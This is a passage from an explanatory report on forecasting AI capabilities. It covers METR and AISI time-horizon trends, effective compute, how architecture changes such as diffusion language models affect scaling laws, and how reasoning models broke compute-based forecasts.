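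The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3. Forecasts using the slowest and fastest rates differ by that factor after about eleven months. A better measurement of today's model would therefore help most with a forecast of a few months, but the choice of doubling time matters much more over two years.

The doubling time also depends on the tasks. For the January 2026 results, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to different testing software. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering an early point and raising a late one makes the trend line steeper, and the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the changes in horizons to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, so much of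 the apparent speed-up does not reflect faster progress in the models. Of the 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest.

METR chose an exponential because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, METR explains that it didn't use a curve that levels off because, while growth is still exponential, small changes in the data greatly change the estimate of where such a curve would level off. The data therefore support the exponential over the period measured, but they can't show when growth will slow down.

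Later measurements have not settled which rate to use. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake in its horizon estimates, so the exact values in the January results are out of date. On 8 May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By mid-August, it had added nothing further to that page. Six months after Claude Opus 4.5, the slowest rate in the table gives a horizon of 10 hours, which METR could measure. The fastest gives 22 hours, so the tasks would be too short to confirm the faster growth if it continued.

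### Cyber ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same kind of estimate for hacking tasks, but uses an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In November 2025, it estimated a doubling time of eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also described performance in some areas as doubling every eight months. In February 2026, AISI revised its hacking estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better in AISI's tests than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, published in May 2026, leaves open whether the two models are a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

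AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This time horizon would grow to 45 minutes in a year if it doubled every eight months, or to 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview, released well within that year, succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, each of which AISI estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. Six tasks are too few to determine the new model's horizon, and some of them may be easier for models than for people. But no doubling time between 4.7 and eight months would have predicted that result from Sonnet 4.5's horizon.

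AISI had tested the 4.7-month estimate by leaving out each model in turn, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single older model was responsible for the trend. The test didn't measure the chance that the next models would depart from the trend, which is the error that mattered here.

AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. Without the limit, recent models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. On its larger simulated attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably still improve beyond that, with recent models gaining the most. A trend measured at a fixed token limit therefore understates what a well-funded attacker could do, and may understate how quickly that ability is growing.

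AISI also estimated the doubling time for METR's tasks, using the 80% success level and models since late 2024. It got 4.2 months, or about 128 days, without Claude Mythos Preview and four months with it. METR's own estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days at the 50% level. Because the estimate depends on the period, the success level and the models included, a forecaster who quotes a doubling time should state all three.

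A trend that gives each model a single release date misses improvements between versions of the same model. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer, stronger one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. A developer that tests its own models before release will also tend to learn of new capabilities before they appear in a trend fitted to public models.

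### What the date stands for

A release date stands in for growth in spending on training, in the arithmetic that chips do for the same money, and in the efficiency of methods. The benefit of a better method can be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. Effective compute is then a product of three things:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × gain from better methods

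Suppose that each year spending doubles, FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3, and better methods multiply effective compute by 3. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.3 × 3 = 7.8 a year, or about 61 over two years. If spending stops growing, the yearly factor drops to 3.9 and the two-year factor to about 15, so the old trend would overstate effective compute after two years by a factor of four. A forecaster could not predict this slowdown from scores and release dates alone, because they reflect only the product of the three factors, and would need separate information about budgets, chips and methods. High-elicitation trends also include gains from better tools and prompts.

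This mixture is also the best argument for using dates. A scaling law fitted to one training recipe leaves out the improvements that developers will make before the next model. For this reason, Pimpale and colleagues point out, predicting from compute within one model family would underestimate future scores. A date trend assumes that such improvements continue at their past average rate, so the forecaster doesn't need to know what they will be. METR's long trend runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to reasoning models in 2025, so it spans several changes in how developers train models.

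Each ordinary innovation is also small compared with the whole trend. In the example above, a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.3 equals about six or seven weeks of progress. If developers find many such methods every year, their timing hardly matters, because the early and late ones roughly cancel out.

That argument fails for a large innovation. A method that gave a tenfold improvement would bring the trend forward by more than a year, and a forecaster cannot predict from the average rate of past progress when such a method will appear or how large its effect will be.

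Suppose a time horizon doubled nine times in six years, an average of 1.5 doublings a year. Half of the growth was steady, at 0.75 doublings a year, and the other half came from two breakthroughs worth 2.25 doublings each. The trend predicts that the horizon will grow by a factor of 2.8 next year. That is a reasonable average, but the horizon will grow by a factor of only 1.7 without a breakthrough and by a factor of 8 with one. If breakthroughs arrive at random, once every three years on average, the chance of at least one next year is about 28%.

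The faster growth since 2024 looks more like the second kind of change. AISI dates its 4.7-month trend from the arrival of reasoning models, and Epoch's index of general ability also started rising faster in 2024. A forecaster in 2023 who extended METR's long trend would have allowed for innovation at the usual rate, but not for this acceleration.

The next change could be a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that growth will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of compute spending. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's compute. Multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, multiplying it by ten requires 5.5 times the total. If the recent gains came mainly from expanding reinforcement learning from a small share, the 89-day doubling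 time is temporary, and extending it for two years would be a mistake.

A forecaster can respond to a change by fitting the trend only to recent models, but that leaves less data. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024. Refitting also comes too late to predict the models that broke the old trend. AISI could see that a doubling time of 4.7 months was too long only after Anthropic and OpenAI had built the two models that showed it.

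## When the architecture changes

Extending a trend over time assumes that new methods will keep arriving at their past average pace. A developer switching to a particular new architecture wants a forecast for that design, but usually has a scaling ladder only for the old one. The old ladder is still useful if the new design saves the same share of compute at every scale, because the developer can then correct the forecast with a single factor. If the saving grows with scale, a design that shows little benefit in small runs can be far better than the old one in a large run.

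### Parallel curves and crossing curves

Suppose that the reducible loss is aC^(−α) for the old design and bC^(−β) for the new one. Both designs have the same floor E, so equal reducible loss means equal loss. Let G be the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old design needs more compute to match the new one. Then

a(GC)^(−α) = bC^(−β)

If the exponents match, C cancels and G = (a/b)^(1/α) at every scale. With a = 10, b = 9 and α = 0.05, for example, G is (10/9)²⁰, or about 8.2. A developer who plans to train the new design with 10²⁵ FLOP can then read the old curve at 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One pair of runs at a single scale is enough to measure G, but because α is so small, a 1% error in the ratio of the two reducible losses changes G by about 22%.

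If the exponents differ, the curves cross where aC^(−α) = bC^(−β). Multiplying both sides by C^β and dividing by a gives C^(β−α) = b/a, so the crossing point is

C* = (b/a)^(1/(β−α))

and the gain depends on scale:

G(C) = (C/C*)^(β/α − 1)

When β is larger than α, G is below 1 for any run smaller than C* and grows without limit above it.

The next table uses the illustrative values a = 10, α = 0.05, b = 20 and β = 0.065. The crossing point is 2^(1/0.015), or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

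| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, old design | Reducible loss, new design | Gain G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.26 | 1.35 | 0.24 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 10²² | 0.79 | 0.74 | 3.8 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.63 | 0.55 | 15 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.56 | 0.47 | 30 |

At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the old design could reach the new one's loss with about a quarter of the compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it would need 30 times the new design's compute to do so, although the two losses differ by only 0.09.

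A developer who compared the designs at 10¹⁸ FLOP might still adopt the new one, perhaps because it runs faster, and assume that the old safety forecast was, if anything, too high. Suppose the old design would score 50% on a hacking test at 10²⁵ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds of success. If models with equal loss have equal ability, the new design would score 95% with the same compute.

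The figure of 30 starts from the new design's compute. If we start instead from an old-design run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the new design could match it with about 14 times less compute. Both figures describe the same two curves, so a quoted gain is ambiguous unless the writer says which design's compute it refers to.

The crossing point is also very sensitive to the exponents. If β were 0.062 instead of 0.065 and b stayed at 20, C* would move from 10²⁰ to about 10²⁵ FLOP. That exaggerates the uncertainty, because it also changes losses that the developer has already measured. Keeping the new design's measured loss at 10¹⁹ FLOP fixed and changing only the slope moves C* to about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and reduces the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP from 30 to 13. If the new design's loss floor, E, were 0.1 higher instead of equal to the old design's, the new design would lose its advantage at 10²⁵ FLOP.

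### From the LSTM to the Transformer

The clearest evidence for a gain that grows with scale comes from comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, which was common in earlier language models. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size, while a Transformer can use attention to look back at any earlier token in its input.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses and fitted a power law to the best runs at each level of compute. In the revised version of the paper, this reducible loss is 39.7C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, where C is compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3,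 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

By the formula above, these two curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute at which the fit begins. The Transformer was therefore ahead throughout the fitted range, and its lead grew with compute.

The models were tiny, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and all of them trained on sequences of only 128 tokens. At 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest Transformer run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest LSTM run about 10¹⁷. The fitted LSTM curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so even the figure of 29 seems to rest on a short extrapolation.

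Gundlach and colleagues also extended the curves to the compute that developers were using. They estimate a gain of about 77 at 2017 levels. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, they estimate a gain of 352 for an early Transformer recipe. This extrapolates compute by a factor of more than 60,000, and they tested how fragile the extrapolation is. Their estimate for all the improvements they counted, from the LSTM to a 2023 model, was a gain of 3,360. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million with the coefficients held fixed instead.

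The evidence that the gain grows with scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how large it is at large scale. Even the finding that it grows depends on a fair comparison between Transformers and LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that an equally thorough search might find LSTM settings that scale better. They tested one obvious alternative, a two-layer LSTM, and it did worse than the single-layer version.

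Most later changes to the Transformer had little effect on the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer and reversed four improvements made since 2017, in the activation function, normalisation, representation of word order and learning-rate schedule. The exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Taken at face value, that gap would roughly double the gain over a 100-million-fold increase in compute, whereas the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer would multiply the gain by more than a thousand. Switching between the training algorithms Adam and SGD also made little difference to the exponent.

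A developer who makes several changes at once should measure their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from each step between the LSTM and the modern Transformer and got a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain from all the steps together was a factor of 7.9. A forecast corrected using the multiplied figure would have overstated the new design's effective compute almost threefold.

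This also complicates forecasts from release dates. The earlier breakdown of effective compute treated spending, FLOP per dollar and the gain from better methods as independent factors. But if the gain grows with compute, a slowdown in spending also slows the apparent progress of methods. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers that introduces no new methods after the first model. All of them use the same mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. The efficiency of the methods grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because the design gives the same twofold gain over that Transformer at every scale.

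### Where designs share an exponent and where they don't

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google, 2022) made a broader comparison with much larger models. It covered more than 100 models of ten architectures, with up to about 40 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model for the same number of steps on web text, then fine-tuned it on tests of language understanding. They found that the best architecture changed with scale.

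The table compares the standard Transformer with the Evolved Transformer, a variant designed through automated search. SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tests.

| Size | Loss, standard | Loss, Evolved | SuperGLUE, standard | SuperGLUE, Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
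| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer's early lead is weak evidence that the two designs' loss curves cross, because its tiny version used 8% more computation per pass than the standard Transformer, which is enough to explain a lead of 0.02 in loss. Its later deficit is stronger evidence of a difference, because at the largest size it did worse despite using 12% more computation. The two designs probably perform about equally at small sizes and then separate, so a forecast from the small models would still miss the difference at larger sizes.

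Other designs fell behind the standard Transformer faster. The Performer replaces attention with an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. When Tay and colleagues tripled the Performer's computation by going from the base to the large size, its loss fell from 2.23 to 2.16, while the standard Transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61. They also tried the Universal Transformer, which passes the text through the same layers several times, as looped language models do. More passes used more computation but didn't improve performance, so they made the layers wider instead.

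Some of these differences may come from how the researchers scaled each design. They warn that they scaled the largest Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, poorly, and its loss was higher than that of the next size down. Because they trained every size for the same number of steps, few of the models had the best split of compute between model size and data. Their results are good evidence that designs can scale differently, but the slopes they report are not the exponents of curves fitted to the best run at each compute budget.

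Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, found a shared exponent instead. They trained English-to-German translation models on up to 512 million sentence pairs. They compared three designs with about 300 million parameters each. One was an encoder-decoder Transformer, which reads the source sentence with one part of the network and writes the translation with another. A hybrid kept the Transformer for reading but used an LSTM for writing. The third was a decoder-only Transformer, which does both jobs with a single network. One formula fitted all three:

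L(D) = s(1/D + K)^p

D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, s sets the height of the curve, and K reflects the limited size of the model. These letters differ from the paper's. The exponent p was 0.285 for all three designs, while s and K varied.

When data is scarce, 1/D is much larger than K, so one design needs (s₁/s₂)^(1/p) times as much data as another to reach the same loss. According to the published values, the hybrid needs about 8% more data than the encoder-decoder, which needs about 33% more than the decoder-only model. Those factors are the same at every loss, so a developer could correct for them.

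The curves cross even though they share an exponent. K is 0.11 for the decoder-only model and 0.057 for the encoder-decoder, so the decoder-only model's size limits it sooner. On the fitted curves, it is ahead up to roughly 10 million sentence pairs and behind after that. A larger decoder-only model would move the crossing. The constant correction holds only while data is the bottleneck for both designs.

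These results don't contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues, because the exponent is for data, not compute, and the hybrid removes attention from only one half of the model. Bansal and colleagues say they don't know whether the finding extends to very different architectures. In their experiments, replacing human translations with machine translations lowered the exponent from about 0.27 to 0.20, a larger effect than changing the architecture had.

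Across the three studies, designs close to the standard Transformer mostly keep its exponent, while designs that replace attention throughout tend not to. This pattern is a reasonable first guess about a new design, but it has exceptions. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists a comparison in which better initialisation of the network raised the exponent from 0.051 to 0.056 without any change to the architecture. With those exponents, the gain from better initialisation would increase by about 25% for every tenfold increase in compute, or threefold over five such increases.

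### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are a current test of these ideas. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token after another. A masked diffusion model trains on text with a random share of the tokens hidden and learns to predict the hidden ones. When it writes, it can fill in several tokens at once, which makes it faster.

Shen Nie and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training compute as an autoregressive one to reach the same loss. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined how much of that gap came from the design and how much from the measurement. They trained about 1,700 models of ten variants on the same text, with five compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. For each variant and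 budget, they trained models of seven to ten sizes and fitted a parabola to the losses to estimate the lowest one, as Meta did for Llama 3. They then fitted a power law aC^(−α) to each variant's five minimums, with no floor on the loss.

Wang and colleagues first changed how they scored the models. An autoregressive model's loss is exact because the model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. A diffusion model can fill in a text in many orders, and researchers have usually averaged over random ones, which gives only an upper limit on the loss. Wang and colleagues instead used the order that many diffusion models follow when they generate text, revealing the token the model is most confident about at each step. This gives an exact loss for the model as people use it.

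They then changed the design to block diffusion, which writes a text in short blocks from left to right and fills in the tokens within each block by diffusion. The encoder-decoder version uses some layers to read the finished text and the others to fill in the current block. For each variant using 10²⁰ FLOP, the last column of the table gives the ratio of its compute to that of an autoregressive model with the same loss.

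| Variant | a | Exponent α | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 40.95 | 0.0618 | 1 |
| Masked diffusion, scored by the upper limit | 49.93 | 0.0623 | 17.8 |
| The same models, scored exactly | 57.87 | 0.0659 | 12.8 |
| Block diffusion, 32 tokens per block | 55.54 | 0.0654 | 9.6 |
| Encoder-decoder, 32 tokens per block | 47.79 | 0.0624 | 7.8 |
| Encoder-decoder, 8 tokens per block | 48.52 | 0.0635 | 4.6 |
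| Encoder-decoder, 4 tokens per block | 45.50 | 0.0627 | 3.0 |

Changing the scoring removed almost a third of the gap without changing the models. The smaller blocks removed most of the rest, partly by making the model more like an autoregressive one. With one token per block, it would generate text in the same way as an autoregressive model.

All the exponents are close to the autoregressive one, so a constant correction is a fair approximation over this range. The small differences between them support little extrapolation, because the results depend heavily on the scoring method. The masked diffusion curve crosses the autoregressive one at about 10³⁷ FLOP with exact scoring, far beyond any foreseeable training run, and beyond 10¹⁰⁰ FLOP with the upper limit. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the relative compute would be about 6 with exact scoring and 16 with the upper limit. Wang and colleagues treat the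 exponents as local to the range they measured.

They also tested the curves at a larger budget of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which they had left out of the fit. At that budget, they trained the autoregressive model and two encoder-decoder versions, with blocks of 16 and 32 tokens. All three losses were about 1.1% higher than predicted, roughly the increase expected from using a sixth less compute. Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the lack of a floor in their formula. The gaps between the designs were close to the predictions, at 0.262 against 0.257 for blocks of 16 tokens and 0.297 against 0.294 for blocks of 32.

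This suggests that a developer with a reliable curve for the old design could correct its forecast for the new one by measuring the gap between the two designs at several small scales and adding it. Errors that both designs share would cancel. But the check covered only a threefold increase in compute, with one random seed and one set of learning-rate and batch-size settings for every model. It doesn't show that the gap would hold over a 1,000-fold increase.

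Researchers disagree more about uniform-state diffusion, which replaces tokens with random ones instead of hiding them, so the model can revise words it has already written. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports fits to models with 25 to 570 million parameters and suggests that this kind of diffusion could eventually scale better than autoregressive models. The argument relies partly on other researchers' comparisons of autoregressive and masked models. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) trained the designs side by side and found that uniform-state diffusion needed about 23 times as much compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. Both papers could be right if uniform-state diffusion overtakes autoregressive models at a scale nobody has reached, but a better scaling exponent in small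 models is weak evidence that it will.

Small runs can predict the loss of larger ones even when the architecture is very unusual. Spiking networks, for example, pass information in brief pulses, somewhat as nerve cells do. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports that a curve fitted to four compute budgets predicted a loss of 2.74 for a run ten times larger than any in the fit, and the measured loss was 2.76. The developer of a new architecture can therefore often predict loss from compute again by training a new series of small models.

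### Equal loss, unequal ability

After an architecture change, training a new series of smaller models to forecast loss doesn't restore the link between loss and test scores. Tay and colleagues found three models with the same pre-training loss but very different scores after fine-tuning. The architectures they tested include the Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, and a version of the MLP-Mixer in which the part that reads the input combines tokens without attention. Their tests include GLUE, an easier forerunner of SuperGLUE, and SQuAD, which measures reading comprehension.

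| Architecture | Parameters | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 738 million | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

A forecaster who used the standard Transformer's loss-to-score curve for the MLP-Mixer would have overestimated its GLUE score by 29 points. Tay and colleagues suggest that one reason some designs transfer badly is that many SuperGLUE tasks require comparing different parts of the input, which convolutions, another alternative to attention, are poorly equipped to do. Predicting the next piece of ordinary web text apparently depends less on that skill.

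In one case, lower loss even came with worse benchmark scores. ALBERT is a Transformer that uses the same parameters in every layer. As Tay and colleagues made it larger, its loss improved from 2.36 to 2.28 to 2.20, but its SuperGLUE score fell from 62.0 to 57.2 to 54.1. They suspect this is partly because their version also shared parameters between the encoder and decoder.

These examples would all have led to forecasts that were too high. Sahoo and colleagues found a design that did better than its loss suggested, which is more worrying because a forecast based on loss would have been too low. They trained an autoregressive model and three diffusion models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 2.1 trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned all four on grade-school mathematics and tested them on GSM8K.

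| Model | Compute needed to match the autoregressive loss in small runs | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 1 | 62.9% |
| Masked diffusion | about 14 times | 58.8% |
| Uniform-state diffusion | about 23 times | 65.8% |
| Hybrid of the autoregressive and masked designs | about 32 times | 33.4% |

The uniform-state model scored highest, although its loss scaled worse than that of two of the other models. Its 2.9-point lead over the autoregressive model on 1,319 questions is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Its 7-point lead over masked diffusion is much harder to attribute to chance. But there was only one fine-tuned model of each kind, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between training runs.

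The autoregressive model was still clearly ahead on six multiple-choice tests. It answered 72.7% of the simpler science questions in ARC-Easy correctly, compared with 53.4% for the uniform-state model. Scores on these tests depend on the probabilities of the listed answers, so they are more closely related to the loss than scores on tests that require a written solution. Wang and colleagues also found that average accuracy on eight tests scored this way followed the order of the losses, and matched it exactly at their three largest budgets. A forecaster who checked the link between loss and accuracy only on tests like these might have trusted it for mathematics too, or for a test that requires a working exploit.

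Losses can't always be compared between types of diffusion model. Sahoo and colleagues point out that each type has its own upper bound on the loss, so a lower value means a better model within one type but not necessarily across types. Exact scoring solves part of this problem, but the result then depends on the order in which the model fills in the text.

Different tokenizers create a similar problem that is easier to fix. Suppose one model divides a text of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another divides it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.5. The second looks worse per token, but both have a total loss of 500, so they predict the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same result, 0.5 per byte. This doesn't work for a system that gives no probabilities to text. The forecaster can only compare that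 system's test scores with those of earlier systems, and needs to fit a new relationship between compute and score.

### Forecasts learned from other training runs

The neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* learns from the records of other training runs instead of using a fixed formula. The paper claims that the network works on architectures it has never seen, but how much this shows depends on how different those architectures were from the ones it learned from.

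The network learned from 144 training runs of Transformers with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, on 24 different datasets. The test on new model families used five Pythia models, which are also Transformers, and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which mixes attention with recurrent layers that carry a memory along the text, as an LSTM does. The claim about non-Transformer architectures therefore rests on a single model. Predicting its performance is a real achievement, especially as it was about seven times larger than any model in the training runs, but the change of architecture was mild, because the model still uses attention, writes one token at a time and has an ordinary loss.

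The network also received the new model's accuracy over the first 20% of training. Most of its advantage over ordinary sigmoids came from that record and its flexible form, since a version without any information about losses achieved about 90% of the reduction in error. If a new design improves unusually fast, some of the improvement will already show in the first fifth of the run. For a planned run of 10²⁶ FLOP, however, the developer would have used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP before getting a forecast. If the model fails every attempt at a hacking test during that time, the record contains only zeros.

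In the same experiments, ordinary sigmoid curves that predict accuracy from loss had about four times as much error on two new model families, Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, as on new runs of familiar models. The researchers gave the curves the correct loss at every step, so the error must come from the link between loss and accuracy. But the new families also differed in size and training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the error was due to architecture.

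*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* covers only classification tests, in which the model picks from a set of answers, and acknowledges that results may differ on tests that require written answers. A diffusion model would be a harder case for the method than OLMo-Hybrid, because one of the network's inputs is the probability of each token in a fixed set of text, and a diffusion model's probabilities depend on which other tokens it has already filled in.

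## When the training regime changes

Reasoning models show what happens to forecasts when developers change the training but keep the architecture. OpenAI previewed the first of them, o1, in September 2024. o1 and its successors are Transformers, like earlier models, but they have had much more reinforcement learning and write longer answers.

### Why pre-training compute was no longer enough

OpenAI used to train each whole-number GPT model with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which counts only the final training run, estimates that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier. The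 exact figures are uncertain, but GPT-5 was clearly better at many useful tasks, such as coding.

Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The new reinforcement learning methods made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match that model's performance after only $20 million of pre-training. Total spending falls from $202 million to $22 million, so a forecaster using a curve fitted to older models would see a ninefold drop in compute and predict a weaker model.

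The tenfold saving comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA, MATH and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. Long reasoning probably helps most on science and mathematics tests like these, and Epoch AI warns that the factor depends on the test. The estimate also combines the effects of o1's additional reinforcement learning and its greater use of inference compute.

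Adding reinforcement learning to total training compute barely changes the forecast. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with reinforcement learning that used only 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, which raises the base-10 logarithm of total compute by 0.016. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the log-odds of a score, a forecast of 50% would rise to 50.4%. The forecaster needs a separate input for reinforcement learning, because a FLOP spent on it had a much larger effect on R1-Zero than one spent on pre-training.

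The old scaling curves may still have held for models trained the old way. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models and used it to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, assuming ten times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. This is one informal comparison across two developers, but it suggests that pre-training still brought the usual gains and that OpenAI had found a more efficient way to improve its models.

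Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5 because reinforcement learning requires many experiments, which take longer and cost more on a large model, and competition left little time for them. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The definition of training compute is also unclear, because a developer who uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one may or may not count the large model's compute. This ambiguity also affects rules that apply above a certain amount of training compute.

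### Putting old and new models on one scale

To find out how the change affected a forecast by date, a researcher needs a measure of ability that covers several years. Most single tests are too hard for the early models or too easy for the late ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, using the formula

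score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(G − d)))

G is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. (These letters differ from the paper's.) A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, then estimated all the values together by least squares. Shifting or stretching the scale would fit the scores equally well, so they fixed the scale by setting d to 0 and s to 1 for WinoGrande, a common-sense quiz.

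Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 1, a hard test has a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 2. An old model scores 27% on the easy test, which gives it an ability of 0.5. A new model scores 73% on the hard test, which gives it an ability of 2.5. These two models have no test in common, but a third model with an ability of 1.5 scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Researchers can use models like the third to work out how much harder the hard test is, and then compare the other two.

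| Model | Estimated ability | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.60 | no |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.81 | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 1.97 | no |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | no |
| o1 | 2.28 | yes |
| o3 | 2.51 | yes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | yes |

(The OpenAI reasoning models used their high-effort settings.)

GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. Ho and colleagues also estimated how ability rises with compute in three Llama families, each with an unchanged training recipe. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units. At that rate, matching GPT-5 would have taken about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute, though the estimate ranges from 16 to 106 times depending on which family's slope is used. A forecast from compute alone would therefore have been badly wrong about GPT-5, even about the direction of the change.

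A single number for a model's general ability predicts its scores on most of the benchmarks fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. On Cybench, the hacking test, most of the available scores were low, so they are little help in estimating how scores rise with general ability. A sudden improvement in hacking alone might barely change a model's general-ability number.

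### The forecast from September 2024

The researchers did not use release dates or compute to place models on the scale, so any trend over time comes from the scores. In data from 2023 onwards, they found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

Ho and colleagues then repeated the forecast as if it were the start of September 2024, extending a straight line through the best models released by then. Over the following year, the best models were slightly above the line. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They chose this starting date because it was the worst for their method. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the line was flatter and the forecast was further below the actual results.

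They also fitted a line with one bend to the whole period, choosing the date of the bend that best fit the data. They give that date as April 2024 in the text and March in the caption of their plot. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. With the older data included, they found a speed-up of about 1.7 times in mid-2024.

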